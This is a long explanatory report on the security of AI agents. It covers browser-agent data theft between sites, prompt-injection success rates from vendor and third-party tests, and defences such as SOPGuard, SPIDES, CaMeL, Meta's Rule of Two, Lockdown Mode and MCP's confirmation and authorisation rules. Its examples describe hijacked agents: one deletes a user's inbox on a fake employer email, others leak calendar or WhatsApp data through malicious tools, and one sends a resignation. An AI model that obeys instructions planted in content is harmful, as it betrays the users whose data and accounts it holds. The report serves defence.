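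The researchers tested whether agents would obey a web page by putting harmless instructions on one and asking each agent to follow them. Atlas in agent mode complied. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused, and one of them cited security rules against following instructions in web content.

The researchers then demonstrated a complete data theft between origins on Atlas. In one version, a page obtained the content of another site's frame, and in the other, the frame obtained the content of the page around it. The second version is more worrying in practice because many pages carry advertisements in frames, whereas most websites that hold secrets don't let other sites display them in a frame. The University of Washington compares it to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's messages.

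The researchers used a simplified planted instruction, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed. For Chrome, Claude and Comet, they found that the conditions for a theft existed but didn't find an instruction that worked, though they weren't trying to develop a sophisticated one.

Memory also carried information between sites, though more slowly. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice likes, drawing on past conversations and pages from different sites. Memory can carry false information in the same way. If an agent once summarised a fake banking page, it might later give the user that page's phone number as the bank's. A list of permitted origins doesn't prevent this, since the agent no longer needs to visit the fake page.

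### How the companies responded

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all the companies more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. The paper lists Perplexity as not replying either, but the university later wrote that Perplexity had declined the report.

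OpenAI's reason is a common one for turning down a security report, but it doesn't answer the study's question of what an attacker could reach after an injection succeeds. OpenAI has acknowledged that training can't prevent every injection. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports a similar experience. The companies whose browsers the firm had exploited declined coordinated disclosure, so it didn't name them. The firm recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents.

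The paper advises people to avoid agentic browsers for now. On their website for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend caution and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer. Microsoft, which makes Edge, funded part of the research through gifts. The results are ten months old, and any of these products may have changed since.

### Cheaper limits

Users and employers can already reduce what an agent can reach by using three limits that are simpler than a new browser design and don't require a model to judge relevance.

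The simplest safeguard is to let the agent work logged out. A hijacked agent then can't read the user's mail or act in their name, but the agent also can't cancel the old Lisbon booking or write to colleagues. Any information in the request itself, such as a passport number, is still at risk.

People also have to remember to turn off logged-in access. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas kept its logged-in setting once they had switched it on, so someone who needs it for one errand may leave it on for the next. Some products are also moving toward logged-in access. Since July 2026, Google's Gemini Spark agent has been able to use the accounts and saved credentials in the user's browser, with permission (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*).

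A separate browser profile is a compromise. A profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and extensions, so a user can create one for the agent and sign in there only to the travel site. The bank and main mailbox logins stay in the other profile. This addresses much of Kohlbrenner's warning, reported by the university, about agents in a browser that holds the user's credentials. But the profile doesn't separate the sites inside it. If the user signs in to webmail there to let the agent find the old booking, an agent that reads unfamiliar hotel pages can again reach the mailbox. The user could avoid this by looking up the booking by hand and pasting in the details, which would take about a minute.

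An employer can also list the sites an agent may use, and OpenAI offers companies site-by-site rules for this. In Chrome, employers turn on auto browse by policy. Berschadski describes controls that block certain transfers of sensitive data and apply an employee's access restrictions to the agent.

An allowlist works well for tasks that always involve the same sites, such as collecting invoices from a company's billing portals, one of Berschadski's examples. It works poorly for the hotel search, because nobody knows in advance which hotel will be cheapest. Anthropic does the reverse for some categories, blocking Claude from sensitive sites such as banks. A blocklist leaves the rest of the web open, including any sensitive sites missing from the list.

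For open-ended research, keeping the agent logged out gives the most protection for the least effort. A separate browser profile is better for a task that needs one or two accounts. Neither prevents harm in an account that the agent has to use.

### Harm on a site the task needs

Webmail shows the problem most clearly. The Lisbon agent needs the mailbox to find the old booking and write to the colleagues, so the mail site must be on the read-writable list. That one origin holds years of private messages, accepts text from any stranger who knows the address, and can send mail to anyone. An agent hijacked by a message in the inbox could forward private mail without leaving the site.

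SOPGuard, the defence Wang and colleagues propose, has this gap because it never asks the user about data that stays on one site. It labels data with its origin when the agent reads it, keeps the label as the agent works with the data, and asks the user before any of it goes to a different origin. In their tests, it eliminated the leaks between sites and slowed the browser by only 2% to 6%.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested SOPGuard on a closed set of 28 imitation websites. In one test, a direct message on a social network contained an instruction for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same network. SOPGuard did not ask for confirmation, and the address became public in all 25 runs. The paper assumes a worst-case attacker who controls the model's output as soon as the model reads planted text. The result therefore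 shows that SOPGuard had no check at that point, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would obey the message.

SOPGuard also interrupted harmless work, which shows that data crossing between sites is a poor guide to whether a transfer is dangerous. Another task was to check a discount on a deal website against the regular price on a shopping search engine, which meant carrying a product name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total.

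Zverev and colleagues' system, SPIDES, tracks who wrote each piece of text and who may read it. Website operators label the parts of their pages, for example marking a customer review as untrusted and a saved address as private. The harness then shows the agent placeholders instead of the labelled text. The agent can ask to see the text behind a placeholder, but after reading untrusted text, it needs the user's approval for any click on a site where the user may have an account.

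In the social network test, SPIDES' rules let the agent type the email address into the profile, because the address and the profile belonged to the same site, but blocked it from clicking "Save changes". The address stayed private in all 25 runs. The discount check needed no approval in 21 of 25 runs.

This precision has drawbacks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, SPIDES completed 86% of ordinary tasks, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent. Across five models, its estimated running costs were roughly double those of an unprotected agent, and it asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers also assumed that users always recognise an unsafe request. The largest obstacle is that website operators would have to add and maintain the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites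 already provide. However, a site that gets its labels wrong can leave private data unprotected.

Even perfect labels would protect only against hostile text and leaked data. If the agent reads a trusted list of the user's own reservations and cancels the wrong one, no untrusted text has influenced it and no data has leaked, so SPIDES would allow the click. The assistant that removed a stranger from the Australian gym's waiting list likewise needed only the gym's own booking system, where nobody had planted an instruction.

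## How often do web pages hijack an agent?

Limits on what an agent can reach matter most when the model follows instructions planted in what it reads. To estimate how often that happens, developers plant instructions in test pages, emails and files and count how often the agent obeys. This attack success rate covers only content that contains an attack. The chance that an ordinary page will hijack an agent is much lower, and it also depends on how common such attacks are.

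### The first tests of Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) announced a trial of the browser extension with 1,000 users that August. The company had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them.

In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for the inbox to be cleared for "mailbox hygiene" and said that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude was processing the inbox and deleted the user's emails without asking. With the new safeguards, it identified the message as probable phishing and did not delete the emails.

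In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". At that rate, about one in nine malicious emails would work. The tests used an experimental autonomous mode in which Claude skipped most confirmations. Willison acknowledged that Anthropic didn't recommend this mode, but doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risks, so the confirmations in the normal mode offered little reassurance.

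That November, Anthropic switched to an attacker that adapts. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a program that tries and combines techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. In Anthropic's chart, the program's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 is 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

The old safeguards had roughly halved the attack success rate in August, but they made almost no difference against these attacks. They did only a little better with an older model, Sonnet 4, lowering the rate from 13.8% to 10.7%. A safeguard that works well against one collection of attacks can be nearly useless against another. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

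### Harder attacks in 2026

By May 2026, the automated browser test had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.8, and attacks in it almost never succeeded. Anthropic therefore worked with professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to collect new attacks in more complex web pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that, across 129 test environments with ten attempts in each, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them.

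Attack success rates are higher when counted by environment instead of by attempt. Without safeguards, at least one of the ten attempts worked in 62.8% of the environments. With safeguards, that fell to 3.9% (five of the 129). The rate by environment better reflects the chances of an attacker who can keep trying.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports the same browser test with stronger safeguards. The test used auto mode, which scans incoming content for planted instructions and has a reviewer model check outgoing actions. None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. One attempt (0.08%) succeeded against Opus 4.8, which is probably the source of the "less than 0.08%" on Anthropic's current safety page for Claude in Chrome.

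| Date and model | Attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot version | 123 prepared cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026, Opus 4.8 | Professionals' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026, Opus 5 | The same test | 3.7% | 0%, in auto mode |

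The table doesn't show a steady improvement, because the attacks changed along with the models. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Opus 4.5 in the third column mainly because its test was harder. Only the models in the last two rows can be compared directly, though their safeguards differ.

Some of the recent gain came from the models and some from the safeguards. Sonnet 5 resisted about 99% of the attempts without safeguards. Mythos 5, a more capable model, was hijacked in 29.7% of attempts without them and in none in auto mode. A developer who used Mythos 5 without those safeguards would therefore have a very vulnerable agent.

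Opus 5 had no failures in 129 environments, but attacks could still work in about 2% of similar environments. The red-teamers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how Opus 5 would do against attacks developed specifically for it. Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty to test that when it published the card.

Results outside the browser were worse. In a coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Opus 5 had the scan of incoming content but no reviewer of outgoing actions. The attacker succeeded at least once in four of the scenarios.

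Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the browser test, so the result can't show how much harmless work the safeguards interrupted.

### Comparing companies

OpenAI has published less detail. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 tests for the GPT-5.5 system card covered only known attacks that arrive through connected apps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give an attack success rate. Google's account of Chrome's defences doesn't give one either.

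Anthropic has published several tests that include its competitors' models. For one, it worked with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and other AI developers, and selected 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others as their makers offered them to the public. The result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

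In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against agents in Claude Code and Codex. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Models | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% (auto mode) | 0.09% on average |
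| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% (Auto-review) | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Sol was much more vulnerable without auto-review, which prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Even with auto-review, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded.

Anthropic paid for the test and published the result in an announcement promoting auto mode, though it never had access to the scenarios. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Opus 4.7, which may have made the newer Claude models look worse, since attacks often carry over between related models. It may instead have made them look better, if Anthropic had already trained them to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7.

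The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, because both agents used a simple browser connection built by Trajectory Labs. The percentages therefore don't apply to Claude in Chrome or to OpenAI's browser products. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have released newer models since. The test is decent evidence that Sol was easier to hijack than last summer's Claude models, but it doesn't show how the products on sale today compare.

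### When small risks add up

Even a 0.5% success rate per attempt can make a hijack likely over many attempts. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 200 attempts, that is about 63% at a rate of 0.5% and about 15% at 0.08%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because whether an attack works depends heavily on the situation and on the model's particular weaknesses, and both stay the same from one try to the next. An agent that ignores a planted review once will probably ignore a similar one later.

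Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a desktop show how large the difference can be. An attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of all attempts against Opus 5. All the successes came in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. If each attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have been expected to succeed at least once in about nine scenarios.

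The 63% figure would be about right for an agent that met 200 unrelated attacks, each drawn at random from a pool like the one in the test. Few people's agents will meet that many. As an invented example, suppose that one page in 10,000 contained a competent attack and an agent read 100 pages a day. It would meet three or four attacks a year, and at 0.5% each, its user would have about a 2% chance of a hijacking that year. The same rate can look different to a company, which would see about 18,000 hijackings a year among a million such users.

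Those hijackings would probably also come in clusters. An attacker who finds a weakness can put text that exploits it on a public page and reach every agent that reads the page. If those agents run the same model with the same safeguards, many could fail on the same day.

Unlike most criminals, laboratory attackers can practise on the exact scenario and try again hundreds of times. Someone attacking a stranger's agent usually doesn't know how it is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic points out these differences, and they are a good reason to think that the published rates overstate the danger from a typical attack. They apply less to a patient attacker who buys a subscription to the same product and practises on that.

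### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The near-zero results since then are consistent with this, because they show that current safeguards stop nearly all of a given set of attacks, while OpenAI was writing about attackers who keep inventing new ones.

Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.8 supports OpenAI's view. The model had almost perfect results on the automated browser test, but when professionals wrote new attacks, nearly a third of them worked against the model without safeguards. Far fewer worked with safeguards, though red-teamers may find ways around those too.

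OpenAI trains a model to find new attacks on its browser agent. The model writes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of the agent's likely reasoning and actions. The model then revises the instruction and tries again before settling on a final version. It found the email that made the agent send the user's resignation, along with strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

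OpenAI then trains the agent to resist these attacks. Outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI has a better chance of finding a weakness before attackers do. But OpenAI says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult.

The damage from attacks that still succeed depends on what the agent can do. If a planted review leads the Lisbon agent to recommend a bad hotel, the user can look at the hotel before booking. But a user whose agent forwards password-reset emails to a stranger could lose several accounts before noticing. Several designs, including Chrome's origin limits, therefore aim to contain the damage when an attack succeeds.

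### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text. The first model writes a short program to carry out the user's request. The second extracts the information the program needs from emails and web pages, but can't call any tools.

Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks fixed rules before every tool call. In the Lisbon task, the program might find the old booking, collect prices from hotel pages, select the cheapest suitable room and prepare an email to the colleagues. A planted review containing "forward the user's inbox to this address" can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the review. A rule could also block the email if the recipient's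 address came from a web page.

The review can still supply false information. If it causes the second model to report that a room costs €40 when the price is €140, the program will continue with the wrong number. CaMeL controls which actions can follow from untrusted text and where private data can go, but it can't ensure that the text is true.

The design also gives up some flexibility. An ordinary agent can react if a hotel page reveals an unexpected deposit, while a program written beforehand can react only in ways its author anticipated. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict ones will block legitimate transfers or send more questions to the user.

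### Two powers out of three

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is a simpler guideline for developers. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three powers:

- processing untrusted input
- accessing sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating with the outside world.

An attacker can steal data by prompt injection only if the agent reads the attacker's text, has access to something worth stealing, and can send it out. If a task requires all three powers, Meta's rule calls for supervision, such as a person's approval.

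The Lisbon agent has all three, since it reads strangers' reviews, searches the user's mailbox, and can make payments and send email. A developer could split the work between two agents. One would search for rooms without access to any account. The other would have access to the mailbox and payment card but wouldn't open hotel reviews.

The split works only if the first agent passes on very little. A free-form summary could carry a planted instruction to the second agent. Passing only a price, the dates and a hotel the user has picked from a list would be much safer.

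Splitting the work doesn't help with the mailbox, because an agent that reads new messages and can send replies has all three powers by itself. Under Meta's rule, it would need approval before sending or have to leave the replies as drafts. That is reasonable for a few emails to colleagues, but it would remove much of the benefit of an agent meant to answer hundreds of customers.

The rule doesn't make every pair of powers safe. An agent without access to private data can still post spam if a web page hijacks it, and one that never reads untrusted text can still make serious mistakes.

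### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI applies similar reasoning in ChatGPT. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that turns off or restricts features through which a hijacked ChatGPT could send data to an attacker. The company introduced the setting for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. This stops an agent from leaking data by opening a web address that contains it. The setting also turns off images in responses, because an app that loads an image from the web can leak data through the image's address. These limits apply whether or not the model recognises an attack.

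A planted instruction can still reach the model through a saved page or an uploaded file and distort its answer. The protection covers the user's data but doesn't make the answers trustworthy.

Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less useful as an agent. On personal accounts, it disables or limits live web access, Agent Mode, Deep Research (including shopping research), live connections to other services and file downloads. With it on, ChatGPT couldn't compare current room prices in Lisbon or book a room. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting and suggests it for those at particular risk, such as executives, or when working with sensitive information.

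An organisation's administrators can soften these restrictions by choosing which connected apps, and which actions within each app, remain available in Lockdown Mode. For example, they could let ChatGPT search the company's calendar but not send invitations. If they also allow invitations, a hijacked ChatGPT could send an outsider confidential text in an invitation, unless another control limits who can receive it.

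## What can an agent protocol enforce?

Agents can work through web pages, but they also reach calendars, mailboxes and other services through connected tools. For this, the agent's application and the service need an agreed message format, which a protocol supplies. The most common protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard.

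MCP recommends that applications ask the user for confirmation, and this recommendation reaches every product that adopts the protocol, but MCP has no way to enforce it. The service that receives a request has more power, because it can refuse the request or hold it until the user answers a question.

### Host, client, server and tool

The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It contains clients, each of which maintains a connection to one server, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP. A server is a program that offers tools, and each tool does one thing, such as creating or deleting a calendar event. A host connected to a calendar, a mailbox and a travel site therefore has three clients, one for each server. The harness is part of the host.

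Suppose a user types "delete this calendar event". The client has already fetched the calendar server's list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, description and the inputs it needs, and may include labels about how the tool behaves. One tool deletes events and needs the event's ID.

The host passes the list to the model, which responds with a call to that tool. If the host allows the call, the client sends it to the server, which deletes the event and returns a result. Someone could stop the deletion at most of these steps.

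| Point in the call | Who could stop the deletion |
|---|---|
| Listing the tools | The server can leave the deletion tool out if the user's permissions don't cover it; the host can hide it from the model |
| Choosing a tool | The model can decline, or ask which event the user means |
| Before the call leaves the host | The host can block it or ask the user to confirm |
| When the call reaches the server | The server can reject it or ask the user a question |
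| After the deletion | Nobody, though the calendar may let the user restore the event |

Neither the host nor the server is well placed to judge the deletion alone, because they have different information. The host has the conversation, so it can compare the call with what the user asked for. The server receives little more than a tool name, an ID and some credentials, but it can look up the event and find that it has 40 guests.

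### What the specification requires

The MCP specification uses the capitalized words MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that developers may set aside for a good reason.

The *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends confirmation but doesn't require it. It says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call, and that applications should present confirmation prompts. Applications should also show the user the details of a call before sending it, so that private data isn't sent without the user noticing. An application that ran a deletion immediately but had a stop button could claim to follow the recommendation that a human be able to deny calls, while ignoring the one about confirmation prompts.

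Servers face firmer requirements. They MUST check the inputs to their tools, control access, limit how often clients can call the tools, and sanitise the outputs. A server can do all of this without the host's help.

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This seems to go further on confirmation, but the "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's rules the word states a requirement only when it is in capitals. The overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

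The server receives the same message whether the user approved a deletion, a saved setting allowed it, or the host never asked. Adding a field for "the user confirmed this" wouldn't help, because the host would fill it in. A company can test hosts and ban those that don't ask, but then the company, not the protocol, is enforcing the rule.

A strict confirmation requirement would also rule out the unattended agents that many developers want. According to an early 2026 post about tool labels on the Model Context Protocol project's blog, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while companies want tools to carry more information about their risks.

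### Four labels and their defaults

A tool annotation is a label that a server uses to describe a tool's behaviour. MCP has had four annotations about risk since March 2025, and hosts mostly use them to decide when to ask for confirmation.

| Label | Question it answers | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
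| Destructive | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same details? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Treat its output as possibly hostile |

By default, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as able to make destructive changes and contact outside parties. Many servers ship tools without labels, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A host that applied them fully would interrupt the user for every call to an unlabelled tool, even a harmless one such as a weather lookup.

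A server that labels its tools accurately would mark calendar deletion as destructive, and also as idempotent because deleting the same event again has no further effect. The open-world label is harder to choose because it applies to the tool, not to each event. Deleting a private reminder affects nobody else, but deleting a meeting may send a cancellation notice to every guest, and one label has to cover both cases.

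A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and use it to delete the user's files. MCP therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. While the labels were under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

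According to the Model Context Protocol post, most hosts trust every server the user has installed. At the time of the post, no host showed the labels in its approval prompts, so users couldn't take them into account either.

The NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does, or what data it reaches, without a new approval. Its guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, but after its second use it switched to a malicious description that led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

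Software can catch this trick by storing a copy of each tool's definition in a registry and raising an alarm when the definition changes. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft recommends such a registry for servers that companies expose to customers. This check wouldn't catch a server that changed its code but not its tool definitions.

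### Two read-only tools that leak a calendar

Labels can mislead even when every server is honest. A tool that lists the user's calendar events and a tool that fetches a web page both only read, so their makers can truthfully label them read-only. A host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then run both.

Suppose a stranger's meeting invitation, like the planted hotel review, contains an instruction for the agent, this time to open a web address with the user's appointments written into it. Neither tool could leak the calendar by itself, but an agent with both can, and none of the labels would give the host a reason to stop it.

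The Model Context Protocol post mentions a real demonstration of this kind. Researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. The code tool was dangerous by itself, so this example is less surprising than the one with two read-only tools. But people often connect tools from several makers in one session, and no maker can know what the others have supplied.

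Only the host has access to the whole combination of tools. It could mark a session as contaminated once a tool returned text from outsiders, then require confirmation before any call that might send data out. Doing this well requires information about which tools read private data, which return text from outsiders and which can send data. The open-world label provides some of that information. When the post appeared, MCP's contributors had five proposals open for new labels or related features, including one written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists what was new in the July specification, includes no new label of this kind.

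Where a rule has to hold, the post advises developers to use network controls or a sandbox, because a label doesn't prevent anything.

### What an access token proves

MCP's main enforced limit comes from OAuth, a standard by which someone lets one application use part of their account at another service without giving it the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how this works for the calendar:

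1. The client contacts the calendar server, which refuses and names the scope it needs. A scope is a named permission, such as reading events or changing them.
2. The client opens a sign-in page in the user's browser and specifies which server it wants to use.
3. The user signs in and agrees to the scopes.
4. The sign-in service issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every later request.

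The server MUST reject any token that the sign-in service issued for a different server, so a malicious server that receives a token can't use it to get into the user's mailbox on another server.

If the user agreed only to let the agent read events, the server refuses the deletion and names the missing scope. The refusal doesn't depend on the model's reasoning or on whether the host asks for confirmation. The client can then send the user back to the sign-in service to request the wider scope, which MCP calls step-up authorisation. Once the user agrees, the token covers that deletion and every later one until it expires.

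Scopes can also be only as narrow as the service allows. In a case the NSA describes, users gave the MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub blanket permission to act for them. A compromised tool could then read their private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. Separate permissions for each repository would have prevented much of this without asking users to confirm anything.

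All of this protection depends on authorisation, which the specification marks as "OPTIONAL", and the NSA reports that many MCP products omit authentication entirely. Products that include it often don't separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. The NSA also objects that MCP doesn't require tokens to expire or give servers a standard way to cancel them, so a stolen token may keep working.

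The July specification came out two months after the NSA's guidance but still leaves authorisation optional. Some older servers have further weaknesses. According to Dhamsania, MCP launched without an authorisation framework and each of the four revisions since has tightened the rules, so a server from the first year may rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped.

### A valid token doesn't show that the user wanted the deletion

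A user who connects a calendar and allows changes has agreed to a category of actions. If the agent deletes the wrong event two days later, the server will accept the request because the token is valid and its scope covers deletion. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives a more alarming example, in which an agent deletes a company's live database with permission the user granted three hours earlier. WorkOS sells sign-in software and a product for this problem, but readers can check its account against the specification.

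WorkOS distinguishes between two things a server might check, whether the client has permission and whether a person is still there. Permission lasts, but a sign-in becomes weaker evidence of the person's presence with every hour. An agent can work for days on one sign-in, often with nobody watching.

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) is an existing standard that lets a server require a recent sign-in. It defines an error that the server can return when a token is valid but the user signed in too long ago. The server specifies the maximum age it will accept, in seconds. The client then sends the user to sign in again and returns with a new token that records the time of that sign-in. Renewing a token in the background doesn't change the recorded time, so the client can't make an old sign-in look new.

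MCP hasn't adopted this standard, so its servers have no agreed way to request a fresh sign-in. A server that needs a person present might misuse the missing-scope error instead. That would be worse than doing nothing, because the client would respond by requesting more permissions for an agent that may be unsupervised.

Even a fresh sign-in proves only that someone was there. A busy user may sign in again to get the agent moving without learning which event it is about to delete. To establish that the user consented to this deletion, the server has to name the event and tie the user's answer to it. WorkOS recommends an approval that works once, expires soon, and covers one user and one exact operation. Without those limits, an agent could get approval for a harmless operation and use it for a different one.

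### How a server can stop and ask

MCP lets a server ask the user a question in the middle of a call, a feature it calls elicitation. Before the July 2026 specification, the server sent its question over a connection that both sides kept open. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead ends the original request by returning a result of type "input_required" that contains the question. The client asks the user, then sends the whole call again with the answer attached.

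The server doesn't have to store anything in between, because it can put what it needs into a block of data that the client returns unread. If the block affects what the user may do, the server MUST check that it hasn't been altered, since a malicious client could change it. The specification also recommends that the block contain the user's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request, so that approval to delete Thursday's dinner can't be used to delete Friday's board meeting.

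The July version also stops servers from questioning users except while handling a request that the user or agent started, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained before the release.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) gives the server two ways to request input from the user. In the first, the host displays a short form, such as "Delete this event and notify 40 guests?" The host MUST show which server sent the request and let the user decline or cancel. The server can wait for an acceptance before deleting anything. But the acceptance passes through the host, so a faulty or malicious host could send one without showing the user the form.

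The second way is for the user to confirm on the server's own page instead of through the host. The server supplies a web address, which the host shows in full and opens only if the user agrees. The host MUST open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from seeing its contents. MCP has had this option since November 2025 and requires it for passwords and payment details.

The server MUST also verify who opened the page. Suppose Alice asks her agent to connect an outside account, receives the page's address, and tricks Bob into opening it. If the server doesn't check, Bob authorises access to his own account and the server links his account to Alice's.

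This is the strongest confirmation MCP offers, because the server can require it without relying on the host to report the user's answer. An agent that operates the user's signed-in browser could still open the page and click "confirm" itself, unless the page required a code from the user's phone or a similar check.

A server MUST NOT send a question to a host that hasn't declared support for elicitation. With such a host, the calendar server must either refuse the deletion or carry it out without asking, and a maker who wants its tool to work everywhere has a motive to let the deletion go ahead.

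### When resuming runs the action twice

After the user answers, the client sends a new call instead of continuing the old one. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, a commentary on the July release, sums this up as "the resume is a retry". If the server did part of the work before it paused, it may do that part again.

Deleting an event by its ID is safe to repeat, but repeating a call that deletes "the next event" removes a second event. Similarly, if a tool emails the guests about a cancelled meeting and then asks whether to cancel the rest of the series, the guests may get the same email twice when the client sends the call again.

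A lost connection can have the same effect. In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, a client could reconnect and collect the rest of a reply. The July version removed this option and requires clients to resend the request under a new number if the reply breaks off. But the server may have finished the deletion just before the connection failed, and the new number makes the repeat look like a new request.

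Read literally, the rule on broken connections has the client repeat a call even if the tool is unlabelled and therefore counts as unsafe to repeat. A careful host would first check whether the event still exists.

The returned block of data doesn't solve the problem either. Its expiry time limits how long someone can reuse it but, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), doesn't guarantee single use. If an action must happen only once, the server has to enforce that. The NSA had already pointed out in May that MCP doesn't directly enforce safe repetition and that developers may overlook it.

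Developers can avoid most of the danger by having the tool prompt the user before it changes anything. For payments and messages, the server should also give each operation its own identifier and record its completion. If the same identifier arrives again, the server returns the earlier result without repeating the operation. Otherwise, a user's approval of one payment would also authorize a second without their knowledge.

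### Agent2Agent and WebMCP

MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent connects it to other agents, often at different companies. Google announced Agent2Agent in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. A user's AI travel agent might use it to pass a booking to a hotel chain's agent.

The hotel's agent can refuse the task, or mark it as needing input and wait, but it can't ensure that the input comes from a person. Its question goes to the travel agent, which may ask the user or answer by itself, and the reply can look the same either way. MCP's forms have the same weakness, but here there is an extra agent between the hotel and the user. To be sure the user has agreed, the hotel needs its own channel to them, such as a sign-in page.

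WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. The agent calls a function that the page has registered, such as one that cancels a booking, instead of looking for the right button. Engineers from Google and Microsoft developed WebMCP in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium. In early 2026 it was a draft, not a web standard, and Chrome offered it to developers as a preview.

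In that draft, the website could require confirmation by having its function pause and request the user's input before cancelling anything. A site could also turn an ordinary form into a tool. The agent would fill in the form, and the user would submit it unless the site allowed the agent to do so.

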